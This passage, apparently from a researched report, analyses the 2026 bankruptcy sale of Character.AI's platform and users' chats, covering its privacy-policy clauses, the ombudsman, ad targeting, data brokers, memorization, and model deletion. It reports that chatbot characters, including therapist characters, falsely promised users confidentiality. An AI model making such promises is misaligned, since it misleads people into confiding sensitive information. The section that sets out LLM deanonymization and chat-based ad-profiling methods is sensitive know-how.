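That passage is the "Business Transfers" clause in the July 1, 2026 version of the policy. According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026), it allows the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with negotiating or closing a merger, a financing, a "sale of company assets" or an acquisition of all or part of the business.

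The July version was almost certainly in effect when the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, captured it on July 19 and had recorded no change by its last capture on October 21. ConductAtlas is less reliable on what the policy says, since a language model writes its summaries. The service withdrew ten clauses it had listed because it couldn't find the quoted text in any of its captures.

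The clause was in the policy before July. The previous known version, dated August 27, 2025, had a "Business Transfers" clause under which the company "may disclose certain information," according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, which relied on a copy the Internet Archive saved in June 2026. The company also hired an investment bank in August 2025 to look for a buyer or new funding, so only a version from before that month could show what it told users before it was thinking about a sale.

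The clause is vaguer than the one that helped 23andMe win approval for its sale in 2025.

| | 23andMe's policy at filing | Character.AI's policy of July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What could happen to the data** | It could be "accessed, sold or transferred" | The company could "disclose certain information" |
| **Deals covered** | Bankruptcy, merger, acquisition, reorganization or sale of assets | Merger, sale of assets, financing or acquisition |
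| **Whether the buyer had to follow the policy** | Yes | The clause does not require it |

The missing word "bankruptcy" probably matters least. 23andMe had added it only in 2022. Judge Walsh thought reasonable lawyers and consumers would see little difference, because selling the company's assets was the same transaction with or without a bankruptcy case.

Regulators were stricter in 2011, when Borders went out of business. The FTC and state attorneys general questioned whether its privacy policy had given customers enough notice that their information could be sold in bankruptcy, according to Inside Privacy's *Texas AG Objections to Transfer of Personal Data*. In a letter to the ombudsman in that case, the FTC said that a clause about selling or reorganizing the business applied when the business would continue, but not when a company was closing and selling its assets piece by piece. Character.AI's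 platform was for sale as a running service, so even the FTC's reading in the Borders case would not have ruled out a transfer.

### The U.S. Trustee's objection

The U.S. Trustee filed an objection to the auction rules on October 27, but much of it was about privacy. The office argued that the court could not approve any sale of customer data without first appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman. The data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates, locations, payment details, photos and chats. Some of it could concern users' health, and some came from minors.

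The office called the business transfers clause "ambiguous" because it lets the company "disclose" personal information but does not mention selling or transferring it. Walsh's 23andMe opinion gives this argument some support. Using a legal dictionary, Walsh distinguished disclosing something, which means making it known, from transferring it, which means parting with it as an asset. He found that 23andMe's sale involved a transfer but no disclosure, since the same employees would be handling the same data afterward. If the two acts are that different, permission to disclose data does not necessarily include permission to transfer it.

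The word "certain" is also a problem because the clause does not specify which information the company may disclose. A user could reasonably take it to mean the records a bidder needs to inspect before making an offer, such as subscription figures. Few people would guess that it meant every conversation they had ever had on the platform. On the other hand, the clause also applies at closing, when the bidder has finished inspecting and is taking over the business. A "Business Transfers" clause would be of little use if it let a buyer look at the user accounts but not receive them.

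The U.S. Trustee also noted that the company had updated the policy on July 1, when it was apparently "actively seeking to sell its assets." The Trustee wanted the company to "make a record regarding previous iterations of the policy," according to Smalley. The record would show whether earlier versions had warned users that their information could be transferred in a sale or reorganization, how the company had told users about changes, and whether it had given them enough notice.

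These requests were sensible because the update looks suspicious, but nobody outside the company could tell how much it changed the policy. At least the opening words of the clause were the same in August 2025. If the rest of the clause was also the same, the July update did not make a sale easier.

The 2005 law on customer data restricts a sale only if the company's policy prohibits transfers, so the U.S. Trustee's argument that the clause didn't clearly permit one was not enough on its own. Walsh was satisfied with policies that "either authorized or did not prohibit" the sale. The closest thing to a prohibition in what the states quoted is the sentence about not selling personal information. The case against the sale therefore depended on showing both that the clause was too vague to authorize a transfer and that this sentence was broad enough to prohibit one.

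### The company's case

Character Technologies argued in a reply filed the same day that the policy in effect on the bankruptcy filing date permitted the sale and transfer of user data, so the law did not require an ombudsman. It also pointed out that Disney, then the only bidder, was not buying personally identifiable information. The U.S. Trustee had conceded this but noted that the company was offering substantially all of its assets, including the platform and its customer data.

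The company was willing to consent to an ombudsman "under appropriate circumstances" and was negotiating with the U.S. Trustee. It seems to have worried mainly about time, since it told the court that it was short of cash and could not support a much longer process.

Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology and a critic of the sale, read the policy much as the company did. She told Smalley that it "reserves the right to disclose user data in connection with a sale," whatever users might expect. But she thought this should not be enough. People accept a privacy policy long before anyone is thinking about a sale, and she wanted customers to have to opt in before their data went to a buyer.

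When Character.AI announced the bankruptcy, it assured users that their data "continues to be protected under our Privacy Policy." Two weeks later, it cited the same policy as permission to transfer the data. Both statements can be true if the buyer has to follow the policy. Saubestre thought a buyer would have to follow it unless users agreed to a change, perhaps in return for some incentive. In November, the states argued that nothing in the deal required the buyer to follow it.

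### Whether "sell" covers the transfer of a whole business

The words "for monetary consideration" are probably there because of how state privacy laws define a sale. California's main privacy law counts an exchange for "monetary or other valuable consideration" as a sale, so a company can sell data without receiving money, for example by letting an advertising firm collect information about users in return for better-targeted ads. Companies that do this often write that they do not sell data for money, which is accurate but does not rule out exchanging it for something else. Character.AI's policy allowed it to share user data with advertising and analytics providers, according to Terms.Law's (2026) automated review of the July version.

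On that reading, the sentence describes the company's everyday dealings with advertisers, not a sale of the company. The California law also supports the distinction. It does not count a transfer of personal information as a sale if the buyer takes control of the business through a merger, bankruptcy or similar deal and uses the information consistently with the law. A buyer that materially changes how it uses the data, contrary to what users were promised, must notify them first.

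Bradley, who studied ombudsmen's reports from 141 bankruptcy dockets, gives another reason to treat the sale of a business differently. In a passage that Walsh quoted, he compares a sale to a "qualified buyer" with a sale of the company's shares. When shareholders sell out, customers deal with a company under new owners, and nobody would normally call that a breach of even a strict privacy policy. Selling the whole business to a similar company that keeps the same promises affects customers in much the same way.

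The comparison works only if the buyer keeps those promises, as the Toysmart settlement required and 23andMe's buyer agreed to do. Smirks and Pangs was a newly formed company, and most of Character.AI's staff had already gone to Disney. If a new owner can do what it likes with the chats, it makes little difference to users whether it also bought the app.

Earlier versions of 23andMe's privacy statement told customers that the company did not "sell, lease, or rent" their individual information without explicit consent, but also warned that it might sell information along with the business. Walsh concluded that the statement authorized the sale even if he considered those earlier versions. Character.AI could likewise argue that a specific clause about selling the business takes priority over a general sentence about selling data.

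But 23andMe also had a separate notice for California residents, which until December 2022 stated in bold that "we do not sell your Personal Information." Walsh treated this notice as "different." He approved the sale partly because 23andMe had removed the bold sentence more than two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and he read the replacement wording as probably referring to website cookies. The source and date of Character.AI's sentence therefore matter. Character.AI has a separate document of regional disclosures for residents of the United States, Britain and Europe. If the sentence appeared on its own in a notice still in effect on October 12, the company could not rely on the 23andMe ruling in the same way.

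The company has the better argument about the policy's wording, at least if the buyer would run the same service under the same policy. Its argument is much weaker if the buyer has no duty to do so. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, which the company released after the auction, describes a platform that "will continue to operate under new ownership." That kind of sale fits the company's argument, but a commitment to keep running the app doesn't bind the buyer to honor the policy.

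### Whether an earlier version still binds the company

Constantin's article gives no date for the sentence about not selling personal information. If that sentence had been removed by October 12, the states would have to argue that it still protected people who signed up while it was in place.

That argument did badly in the 23andMe bankruptcy, where Walsh looked only at the policy in effect on the filing date. California argued that 23andMe's later notices broke state law and were void, so they had never replaced the old promise not to sell. Walsh replied that an unlawful policy is still a policy, giving the example of a construction firm that hires only men.

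Walsh expected a judge to be more likely to appoint an ombudsman if someone pointed out a significant last-minute change, and the U.S. Trustee's complaint about the July update gave the judge that reason to appoint one. Such changes are a risk because, as Bradley notes, worries about reputation can stop a healthy company from exploiting customers' data but matter less to one in financial distress.

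Consumer protection law is more favorable to the states. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy to allow sharing. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to information already collected was an unfair practice. The agency has since told companies to get people's active consent before making this kind of change. By that standard, the promises Character.AI was making in 2023 still apply to chats from that year, despite any edits to the policy in 2026.

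This would help many people, because most of those who ever used the platform had left it by 2026 and have probably never seen or agreed to the July policy. The ombudsman in the 23andMe case made a similar point about customers who rarely logged in.

Sorting the archive by version would take work, but the company may already have done some of it. Jones reports that, according to the states' filings, the company told its proposed buyer that it kept records of the source of each model's training data and of the consents and policies that applied. If the records are as good as that suggests, they could resolve many of the U.S. Trustee's questions about earlier versions. They could also show that the company had warned users about a possible sale from the beginning, in which case most of this argument by the states would fail.

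### Whether a chatbot's promise counts

The U.S. Trustee's objection also described what characters had said about privacy. It repeated the therapist character's promise from the tests by Hengesbach and Winters, which the states had already cited. It also quoted a reply that began, "Not without your explicit permission," and called the chat "a safe, confidential space." The objection added little new evidence that characters make such promises, but it brought a federal office into the argument.

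Under Walsh's approach, the replies would not count as part of the company's privacy policy for bankruptcy purposes. He counted only the formal document, "as a lawyer would understand that term." If a company's own web pages don't qualify, a chatbot's reply is very unlikely to qualify either.

Consumer protection law covers informal statements as well as formal documents. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to that person's decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Many states apply a similar test.

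A promise of confidentiality clearly matters to someone deciding what to tell a therapist character. Two other issues are harder, and the first is whether the promise counts as the company's. The company's language model generates it, on the company's service, when a user asks what will happen to their information. Users invent many of the characters, so the company could argue that it is no more responsible for what a character says than a publisher is for promises made by a character in a novel. But a novelist writes the character's lines, while a user who creates a therapist on Character.AI usually writes only a short description.

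A tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar defense in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The decision does not bind American courts, and the case was easier in one respect because customers do not expect fiction from an airline's chatbot.

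The other issue is whether a reasonable user would believe the promise. The company's warning to treat everything as fiction is good enough for most of a conversation with a pirate or a vampire. It works less well when a user stops role-playing to ask what will happen to the chat. The written policy doesn't help the company much either. Under that policy, according to Terms.Law, users don't have to provide sensitive personal information and are asked to leave it out. But a user who left it out would have little to discuss with a therapist character.

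In its lawsuit against the company, Kentucky goes beyond individual replies and alleges that the technology itself "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions," as quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*. If a court accepted this claim, the promises of confidentiality would be evidence of how the product got users to confide in it, whether or not each promise was binding.

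No American court had decided in this case that a character's promise counted as the company's. The states have a reasonable argument, and it is probably strongest for the therapist characters and for replies after June 2025, when consumer groups complained to regulators about this promise. Winning might not get users much money, because their claims for damages would normally be against the bankrupt company, and a buyer in a Section 363 sale can usually avoid such claims. The promise is more useful to the states as a reason for the judge to stop the transfer or attach conditions to it, which is how the FTC used Toysmart's promise in 2000.

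### The ombudsman

On October 29, the day before the hearing on the auction rules, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia joined the U.S. Trustee's objection in full. Their argument was only two paragraphs long, according to *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* (Rijo, 2026). They added one point of their own, that the company's request to the court did not make it "readily apparent" that it wanted to sell the entire platform as well as the license for Disney. This mattered because an ombudsman would have little to review if Disney's license were the only thing for sale. The same coalition had signed the October 14 notice. Florida had since joined that notice separately but did not sign this filing.

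At the October 30 hearing, Judge Shannon did not require an ombudsman, but he "strongly encourage[d]" the company to consider one, according to an MLex account quoted in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*. The company then had no buyer for the user data, so he could put off deciding what the privacy policy meant.

Before November 18, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman. The company had already offered to consent on the right terms, so it may have agreed to the order. 23andMe similarly agreed to an ombudsman after Walsh declined its request to rule that it didn't need one, and Walsh later wrote that the law might not have required one in that case. The appointment in Character.AI's case therefore doesn't mean that Shannon thought the policy prohibited the sale.

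The U.S. Trustee chose Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman and filed the notice of her appointment on November 18, according to the list of court filings in Jones's article. Oregon's attorney general announced the appointment the same day. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) spells her name "Thompson" and describes her as a data privacy expert. The announcement also calls her an "independent watchdog," which is fair, and a "court-appointed monitor," which suggests more power than an ombudsman has. Thomson can advise the judge before a sale but can't block one, and the announcement gives her no role in checking what the buyer does afterward.

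Nguyen describes Thomson's task as covering any sale that includes users' accounts, chats or other sensitive data, as well as the running of the platform and "AI-related assets." The bankruptcy law's definition of personally identifiable information was not written with AI models in mind, and it leaves some doubt about whether the text of a chat qualifies. By Oregon's description, Thomson can consider chats and AI models without settling that question first. North Carolina's attorney general expects her to file reports that identify privacy problems and propose protections before any assets are sold, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

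The ombudsman, appointed on November 18, had little time to do her work. The law requires an appointment at least seven days before the sale hearing, so hers would have been a day late for the company's original hearing date of November 24. The later schedule gave her 15 days, and the move to December 7 gave her 19. The ombudsman in the 23andMe case filed his report about six weeks after the court ordered his appointment, and that company had far fewer customers.

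Thomson also started work before the winning bidder was known. Bids were not due until November 24, and the auction on December 1 left six days to examine the winning terms before the hearing. According to Rijo, the contract that Smirks and Pangs had signed on November 16 depended on a court order transferring the chats without further consent from users. A buyer might want such an order even if it had no doubts about the privacy policy, but this condition meant that Thomson would have to advise the judge on whether the consent users had already given was sufficient.

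There was no public sign of a report or findings from her by December 6, although she may have filed something with the court that had gone unnoticed.

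## The Consumer Federation of America's warning about advertising, data brokers and AI training, November 2026

Six days before the U.S. Trustee gave notice of Thomson's appointment, the Consumer Federation of America wrote to Judge Shannon about what a buyer might do with the chats. That question had received little attention in the argument over the privacy policy.

### The letter

Ben Winters, the Consumer Federation of America's director of AI and privacy, warned in a four-page letter dated November 12, 2026, that the chats could be abused, "especially by data brokers, advertising tech companies, and surveillance contractors." The court put the letter on the public docket on November 16, according to Rijo.

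Winters listed what people tell a chatbot over months of conversation, including their sexual orientation, gender identity, medical conditions and conflicts at work. He thought chat logs revealed more than social media profiles because people had written them in a "conversational, unguarded manner." That seems right, since people write social media posts for an audience and most Character.AI users probably thought they had none. He added that the company also held any voice recordings, photos and videos that users had uploaded. He enclosed the federation's tests of therapist characters that promised confidentiality.

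The letter was not a formal objection and did not request any action from the judge, so Shannon had nothing to rule on. It cited no section of the Bankruptcy Code, no lawyer signed it, and it ended with an offer to help. Winters wrote it two days before the company named a bidder for the platform. He had no evidence about any particular buyer, so his list of likely abusers consisted of industries that would have a use for the chats.

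Privacy advocates used stronger language with reporters. Winters told Bloomberg Law that the sale was among the biggest nightmare scenarios, if not the biggest, according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, a privacy group that had signed the federation's 2025 complaint, called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge." That overstates it, because state privacy laws still apply to a bankruptcy sale, as the judge in the 23andMe case held. Her remark is more accurate about the old company's promises, which sometimes do not bind a buyer.

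### Advertising

Character.AI already sold advertising, and its advertising accounts were among the assets for sale. A new owner could use the chats to target ads without sending the chats to anyone. It could have a language model read each user's conversations and save a few labels, such as "recently divorced" or "trying to lose weight," then pick ads to match.

To reach the same people on other sites, the owner would convert each user's email address into a fixed string of characters, called a hash, and upload the list of hashes to an advertising platform. The platform hashes its own users' addresses in the same way. When two hashes match, the platform can tell that both accounts belong to the same person, and it can show that person ads or look for similar people. The chats would stay on the owner's servers, but uploading a list called "recently divorced" would reveal something about everyone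 on it to the platform.

There is good evidence that software can extract this kind of information from conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined notes that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users to personalize later answers. Of the notes, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, 52% contained psychological information, and 84% were directly based on what the user had written. The researchers then had smaller, openly available models imitate the note-taking. The results were only about 60% similar in meaning to ChatGPT's notes, but a buyer with a modest budget could build a similar tool.

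It would work less well on role-play, because a model might attribute a fictional character's troubles to the user. Advertisers can tolerate many such mistakes, since a badly aimed ad costs very little. Users might find them more troubling, for example if they saw ads for divorce lawyers after writing a story.

Companies have used confidential information this way before. In 2023 the FTC charged that BetterHelp, an online therapy service, had given Facebook, Snapchat and others its users' email addresses and information from a health questionnaire for advertising, after promising to keep such information private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. It was an operating business with more of a reputation to protect than a newly formed company buying a failed app would have.

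Nobody has shown that Character.AI used the text of its chats to target ads, or that any bidder planned to. The company told the court that it did not share chats for advertising. The technique is proven and the financial motive is clear, but the rest of the concern is speculation.

### Data brokers

A data broker gathers information about people from many places and sells it, usually without ever dealing with them. Its main difficulty is working out which records belong to the same person, which an email address mostly solves. If a Character.AI user signed up with the address she also uses for online shopping, a broker could attach her chats to a file that already has her name, home address and purchases.

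An IP address is a weaker link because a whole household often shares one and it can change from week to week. Still, a broker that sees the same IP address and device at the same hours in another dataset can make a reasonable guess about who the user is. The records for sale included both kinds of link.

There is a market for such files. For a 2023 study, Joanne Kim, a researcher at Duke University, asked 37 data brokers for information about people's mental health, and 11 were willing to sell it. Some offered names and addresses of people with depression or anxiety. Kim was buying lists, though, and no broker is known to have bid for Character.AI or to have bought chat logs on anything like this scale. A broker would more likely get the chats through resale by the first buyer. Oregon's attorney general complained later in November that nothing would stop the buyer from "selling it again,"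 as Duncan reported.

Removing email and IP addresses from the chats before they are transferred would protect users less than it once did. It would have given most people fair protection when tracing an unnamed writer took a human investigator hours, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can now do this work in bulk.

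Their method starts with a model that reads everything a person has written and extracts clues to identity, such as a profession, a city or a hobby. Software then converts those clues into numbers, quickly compares them with the numbers for many other profiles, and keeps the closest candidates. Finally, a model compares the best candidates in detail and either names a match or declines to. The researchers tested this on people whose identity they could check. They matched accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with LinkedIn profiles, matched users across Reddit's film communities, and split individual Reddit users' histories in two to see if the method could rejoin the halves. At a setting where nine in ten claimed matches were correct, the method found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older technique found almost none.

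Another of their tests is closer to the Character.AI case. Anthropic had published interviews that its AI conducted with people about their work, with identifying details removed. An AI agent with internet access could identify some of the participants from the conversations alone.

These results probably overstate the danger to a 15-year-old. The method needs something to match against, and a schoolchild has no LinkedIn profile and may have written little in public under her own name. Role-play would also add false clues to the text. Adults who talked about their jobs are more exposed, and so is anyone whose chats reach a person who already knows them. But Character.AI users often left far more text than forum users do, and models have improved since February.

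Wrong matches matter too. If a broker made a million matches and one in ten was wrong, 100,000 people would have somebody else's eating disorder or debts in their files, with little chance of finding out.

The third group on Winters's list, surveillance contractors, could use the same methods to search for people by their beliefs or where they live. The evidence that any of them wanted these chats is even weaker. Chats can also become public without anyone selling them. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that research on AI and privacy focuses too much on memorization, cites reports that Google's search engine had indexed people's ChatGPT conversations and 370,000 conversations with Grok, another chatbot. Each additional company that holds a copy of the archive could expose the chats in a similar way.

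### Training AI models

Jones points out that Character.AI trains its models on users' chats and acknowledges that the data it processes may contain personal information.

To turn chats into training data, a company typically removes account details, spam and very short exchanges, then arranges the rest into examples. Each example contains the conversation up to some point and the reply that came next. The model tries to predict that reply one word or part of a word at a time, and the training program adjusts the model slightly whenever the prediction is off. The company can also use signs of what users liked. If someone rejected two replies and continued with a third, it can train the model to prefer replies like the third.

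A buyer could train AI on the old chats to improve the same app, or license them to another AI developer. Licensing worries privacy advocates more because the chats would go to a company with no relationship to the people who wrote them. No one has produced evidence of such a plan. It is also unclear which chats Character.AI itself used for training. Kentucky alleges that they included minors' emotional disclosures. Megan Garcia's lawsuit was dismissed in October 2026 after the settlement, and Jones notes that it left open whether her son's chats were still in the dataset or had been used to train a model.

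### What a model keeps of a conversation

Winters also argued in his letter that the problem "may not stop at the logs," in Rijo's summary, because users' chats are built into the company's language models. If Winters was right, deleting a chat from the archive would not remove it entirely.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and every training example changes many of them a little. One user's chat isn't stored in any single place in the model, so nobody can look it up or delete it like a file. Most of what a model learns from a chat is general, such as how a teenager complains about school, but models also memorize some passages and can reproduce them word for word, or nearly so.

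Researchers measure this by planting made-up strings, called canaries, in the training data and then trying to get the model to produce them. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) reviews the results. The most consistent finding is that models are more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel reported in 2022 that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates therefore greatly reduces leaks. Other defenses also reduce leaks from models fine-tuned on personal data but do not necessarily eliminate them.

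Character.AI's models are therefore unlikely to reproduce a single remark from one old chat verbatim. The risk is greater for people who repeated themselves, and active users spent about two hours a day on the platform. Someone who began every new conversation by explaining the same family situation, with the same names, may have put it into the training data hundreds of times. Software that removes exact duplicates would miss many of those versions because the wording would vary slightly.

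Language models can memorize personal details from text they only read during fine-tuning, so a model trained to write a character's replies could still leak details from users' messages. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real and synthetic data in which personal details appeared only in the text the model read, never in the text it was learning to write. They then probed the models and found that they had memorized some of those details. How much they memorized depended on the language, the task, the size of the model and how often a detail appeared. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single example has much influence, cut the leakage sharply in some settings but could make training unstable. There is no public record of whether Character.AI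 used it.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) studies a situation even closer to this one, in which a company fine-tunes a model on users' long conversations and an attacker who can only send it questions tries to recover details about a particular user. The paper assumes a chatbot that remembers its users between conversations and was written with medical and legal services in mind, so its results would not carry over directly to a role-playing app. But the attacker has only the access that any member of the public with an account would have.

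The buyer would be in a much stronger position because it would have the models themselves. Models trained to behave as chatbots rarely emit their training data when prompted in standard ways, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), but further fine-tuning can change that. In one experiment, a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and extracted pieces of New York Times articles that the model had memorized in earlier training. Someone who tested Character.AI's app and found no leaks would therefore know little about what its owner could extract.

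Memorization hardly matters if the buyer also gets the chats, since it could just read them, but it becomes important when some chats are excluded from the sale. If a court excluded minors' accounts but let the buyer take models trained on them, the buyer would still get whatever the models had retained from those chats, along with the commercial benefit of the training. How much Character.AI's models retained is unknown. Nobody has published a test of them, and private chats are harder to memorize than news articles, which many websites copy.

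### Model deletion

Winters told the judge there was "precedent for demanding algorithmic disgorgement." Disgorgement is an old legal remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up what it gained. Algorithmic disgorgement, also called model deletion, is an order to destroy an AI model built on improperly obtained data. The FTC first used it in 2019, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*.

| FTC order | What the company did, according to the FTC | What it had to destroy |
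|---|---|---|
| **Cambridge Analytica (2019)** | Deceived Facebook users to collect their data through a personality quiz | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| **Everalbum (2021)** | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Models and algorithms built with biometric information from the app |
| **WW International and Kurbo (2022)** | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | Specified children's data and any models built with data from children under 13 |

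The Kurbo order is the closest match. If Character.AI trained its models on the chats of children under 13 whose parents had not consented, the same reasoning would apply to those models. It could apply to an entire model even if only a small part of the training data came from those children, because there is no reliable way to remove one group's chats from a model without changing the rest. Jones reports that the states cited the Kurbo and Everalbum orders when they asked Shannon on November 20 to keep certain models out of the sale.

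Both of those orders were settlements, so no judge had to decide whether destroying a model was a fair penalty. Cambridge Analytica did not settle, but the FTC issued its order anyway after the company filed for bankruptcy and never answered the complaint. Bankruptcy evidently doesn't rule out model deletion, but because Cambridge Analytica had stopped defending itself, its case is weak support for imposing deletion on a business that someone wants to buy.

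A bankruptcy judge at a sale hearing also has a different role from the FTC, which accuses a company of breaking the law and then seeks a remedy. Shannon had to decide whether to approve a sale, and no one had proved in his court that Character.AI obtained its training data illegally. He could more easily exclude the models from the sale than order them destroyed. They would then stay with the estate, where a regulator could still take action against them.

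*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy's scope has grown since the first cases, which all concerned data that a company had allegedly collected unlawfully. Roberts (2026), in *Disgorgement & Destruction*, discusses the New York Times's attempt to use it against OpenAI in a copyright case. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) recommends data deletion and disgorgement, among other remedies, for harm from social media and chatbots. The institute consulted state attorneys general and plaintiffs' lawyers, who have an interest in a longer list of remedies, as well as technologists and scholars. In Europe, the board that coordinates data protection authorities has identified deleting a model as a possible response to unlawful use of personal data. Character.AI has European users, so a buyer of its models would have to consider that risk.

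Deleting Character.AI's models might destroy less value than it would have a few years ago. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, writing about AI companies in bankruptcy, point out that the debtor often controls only the fine-tuning it added to a model someone else developed. Character.AI had moved to open-weight models, so if its fine-tuned versions were destroyed, a buyer could still use the published ones. The buyer would lose the fine-tuning that made characters sound the way users liked, which is also the part most likely to have come from users' chats.

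### Whether the sale should wait

Jones, writing in Tech Policy Press on November 24, wanted Shannon to pause the sale of both the data and the models until the court knew how the company had built the models and "if those assets should be sold at all." His argument is mostly about timing. An order to delete the models is much harder to carry out once a buyer owns them, has combined them with its own and has perhaps passed copies to others. Before the sale, a reviewer has one seller to question and one set of records to read. The records Character.AI said it kept on its training data would have been the place to start.

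The first argument for going ahead with the sale is that, at the August rate, about five weeks of losses would have used up the $10 million bid. Users also leave an app in bankruptcy, and a model that seemed good in October looks worse each time a competitor releases a better one. A review lasting months would probably have ended the sale rather than delayed it.

Delay also put the data at risk. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, reports a $2.5 million cap on payments to cloud and safety vendors whose loss could wipe out the data. That could have destroyed the records of where the training data came from and evidence for Kentucky's lawsuit, though some users might have been glad to see their chats disappear. Losing the safety vendors would have been worse, since people were still talking to the characters every day.

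Gotberg (2025), a law professor who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee after 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, objected more broadly that protecting consumers' data is not mainly a bankruptcy problem, because healthy companies sell the same kind of data and raise the same concerns. She said special rules for bankruptcy would protect consumers poorly and encourage "destructive strategic machinations" by companies trying to avoid them. She was talking about new laws, not one judge's timetable, but her point also applies here, because if Character.AI had found a buyer in 2025, it could have handed over the chats without a judge or ombudsman.

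That is a good argument for a general privacy law, but a less convincing reason for Shannon to hurry. A Section 363 buyer gets protection from old claims that an ordinary buyer doesn't, and it seems fair for the court to ask where the assets came from before granting that protection.

Jones's strongest point is about the models, and pausing only their sale would have cost much less than pausing the whole sale. The company could have sold the app, the brand and the accounts of adults who agreed to the transfer, and kept the fine-tuned models until someone had checked the records. The buyer could have run the characters on open-weight models in the meantime, though users would have noticed the difference and bidders would have paid less. Thomson was well placed to check the records, since her review already covered AI-related assets. If they were good, she might have needed only a few weeks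 to find out whether minors' chats had been used to train a given model. If they were poor, the buyer would have had as much reason as the states to want to know before closing.

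## The $10 million contract for the platform and its chats, November 14 to 17, 2026

On November 16, the day Winters's letter became public, Character Technologies filed a signed contract to sell the chats he was worried about. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had been formed three days earlier.

### A newly formed bidder

On Saturday, November 14, the last day the auction rules allowed, Character Technologies named Smirks and Pangs as the stalking horse bidder for the assets Disney did not want. The bidder was formed on November 13, according to Delaware corporate records cited in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

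Investors often set up a new company for a single purchase so that anyone who later sues the business generally can't reach their other assets. The date is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it made the buyer hard to judge, because Smirks and Pangs had no customers and no record of handling anyone's data. The Toysmart settlement would have allowed a sale only to a company in a related market, and the judge in the 23andMe case was reassured by the "familiar leaders" behind that buyer.

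Character Technologies told the court that the bidder had no connection to it apart from the deal, but it did not name the bidder's owners, so outsiders could not check this. Kai McPheeters signed the contract for Smirks and Pangs as "Authorized Signatory," which did not show who was funding the bid. Later in November, after the judge insisted, the company identified the backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

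If another bidder won the assets, Smirks and Pangs would receive a break-up fee of $350,000, or 3.5% of its $10 million price. That was the same percentage as Disney's fee and not unusually high. In another Chapter 11 sale that included customer data, the retailer Francesca's offered its stalking horse 3% of a $7 million price plus $150,000 for expenses, according to Bondoro's *Francesca's Acquisition*. The two amounts total just over 5% of the price. The best argument for paying Smirks and Pangs any fee was that no one else had publicly offered to keep the app running.

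The November 14 notice did not include the contract. The company filed the 60-page document two days later, with another 65 pages showing how it differed from the blank form of November 5. Objections to the choice of bidder were due at 9 p.m. on November 18, which left about two days to read it.

### What the buyer would get

For its $10 million, Smirks and Pangs would receive the website and apps, the brand, and all of Character.AI's models and their weights. It would also get users' account information, the content of their chats, advertising and analytics data, nine patents, and the accounts through which Character.AI earned money from third-party ads. Disney's license also covered nine patents, probably the same ones. If so, Smirks and Pangs would own them and Disney could keep using them.

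Rijo notes that the user data included records of people's consents, advertising opt-outs and age checks. A new owner would need these records to honor opt-outs and set aside children's accounts. The contract would give the buyer the records but wouldn't require it to act on them.

Smirks and Pangs also agreed to take over certain liabilities and 55 of the company's contracts. To take over a contract in bankruptcy, a buyer or seller normally has to pay whatever the debtor owes on it (the cure cost), so some of the company's suppliers would get their overdue bills paid. The company planned to send a separate notice to businesses whose contracts might change hands, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. Rijo reported in October that it had proposed notifying users through blog posts and in-app links instead of mail, though the links would reach only people who still opened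 the app.

The cash price was less than twice the company's August revenue. It came to about 83 cents per monthly user, or 6 cents for each of the 163 million people who had ever used the service. The low price made sense because the platform was losing money, but it also made the lack of any limit on resale more worrying, since the buyer could recover its money by earning only a little from each person's data.

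Smirks and Pangs owed a $1 million deposit by November 18. The sale had to close by December 31, two weeks later than the exit date in the blank form.

### Statements that end at closing

The signed contract contained statements by Character Technologies, known as representations, about users' privacy consents, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. Rijo found that the blank form had none of these. If a representation is found to be false before the deal closes, the buyer can often withdraw or negotiate a lower price. Buyers usually ask for representations, so Smirks and Pangs had presumably noticed some of the same risks as the states.

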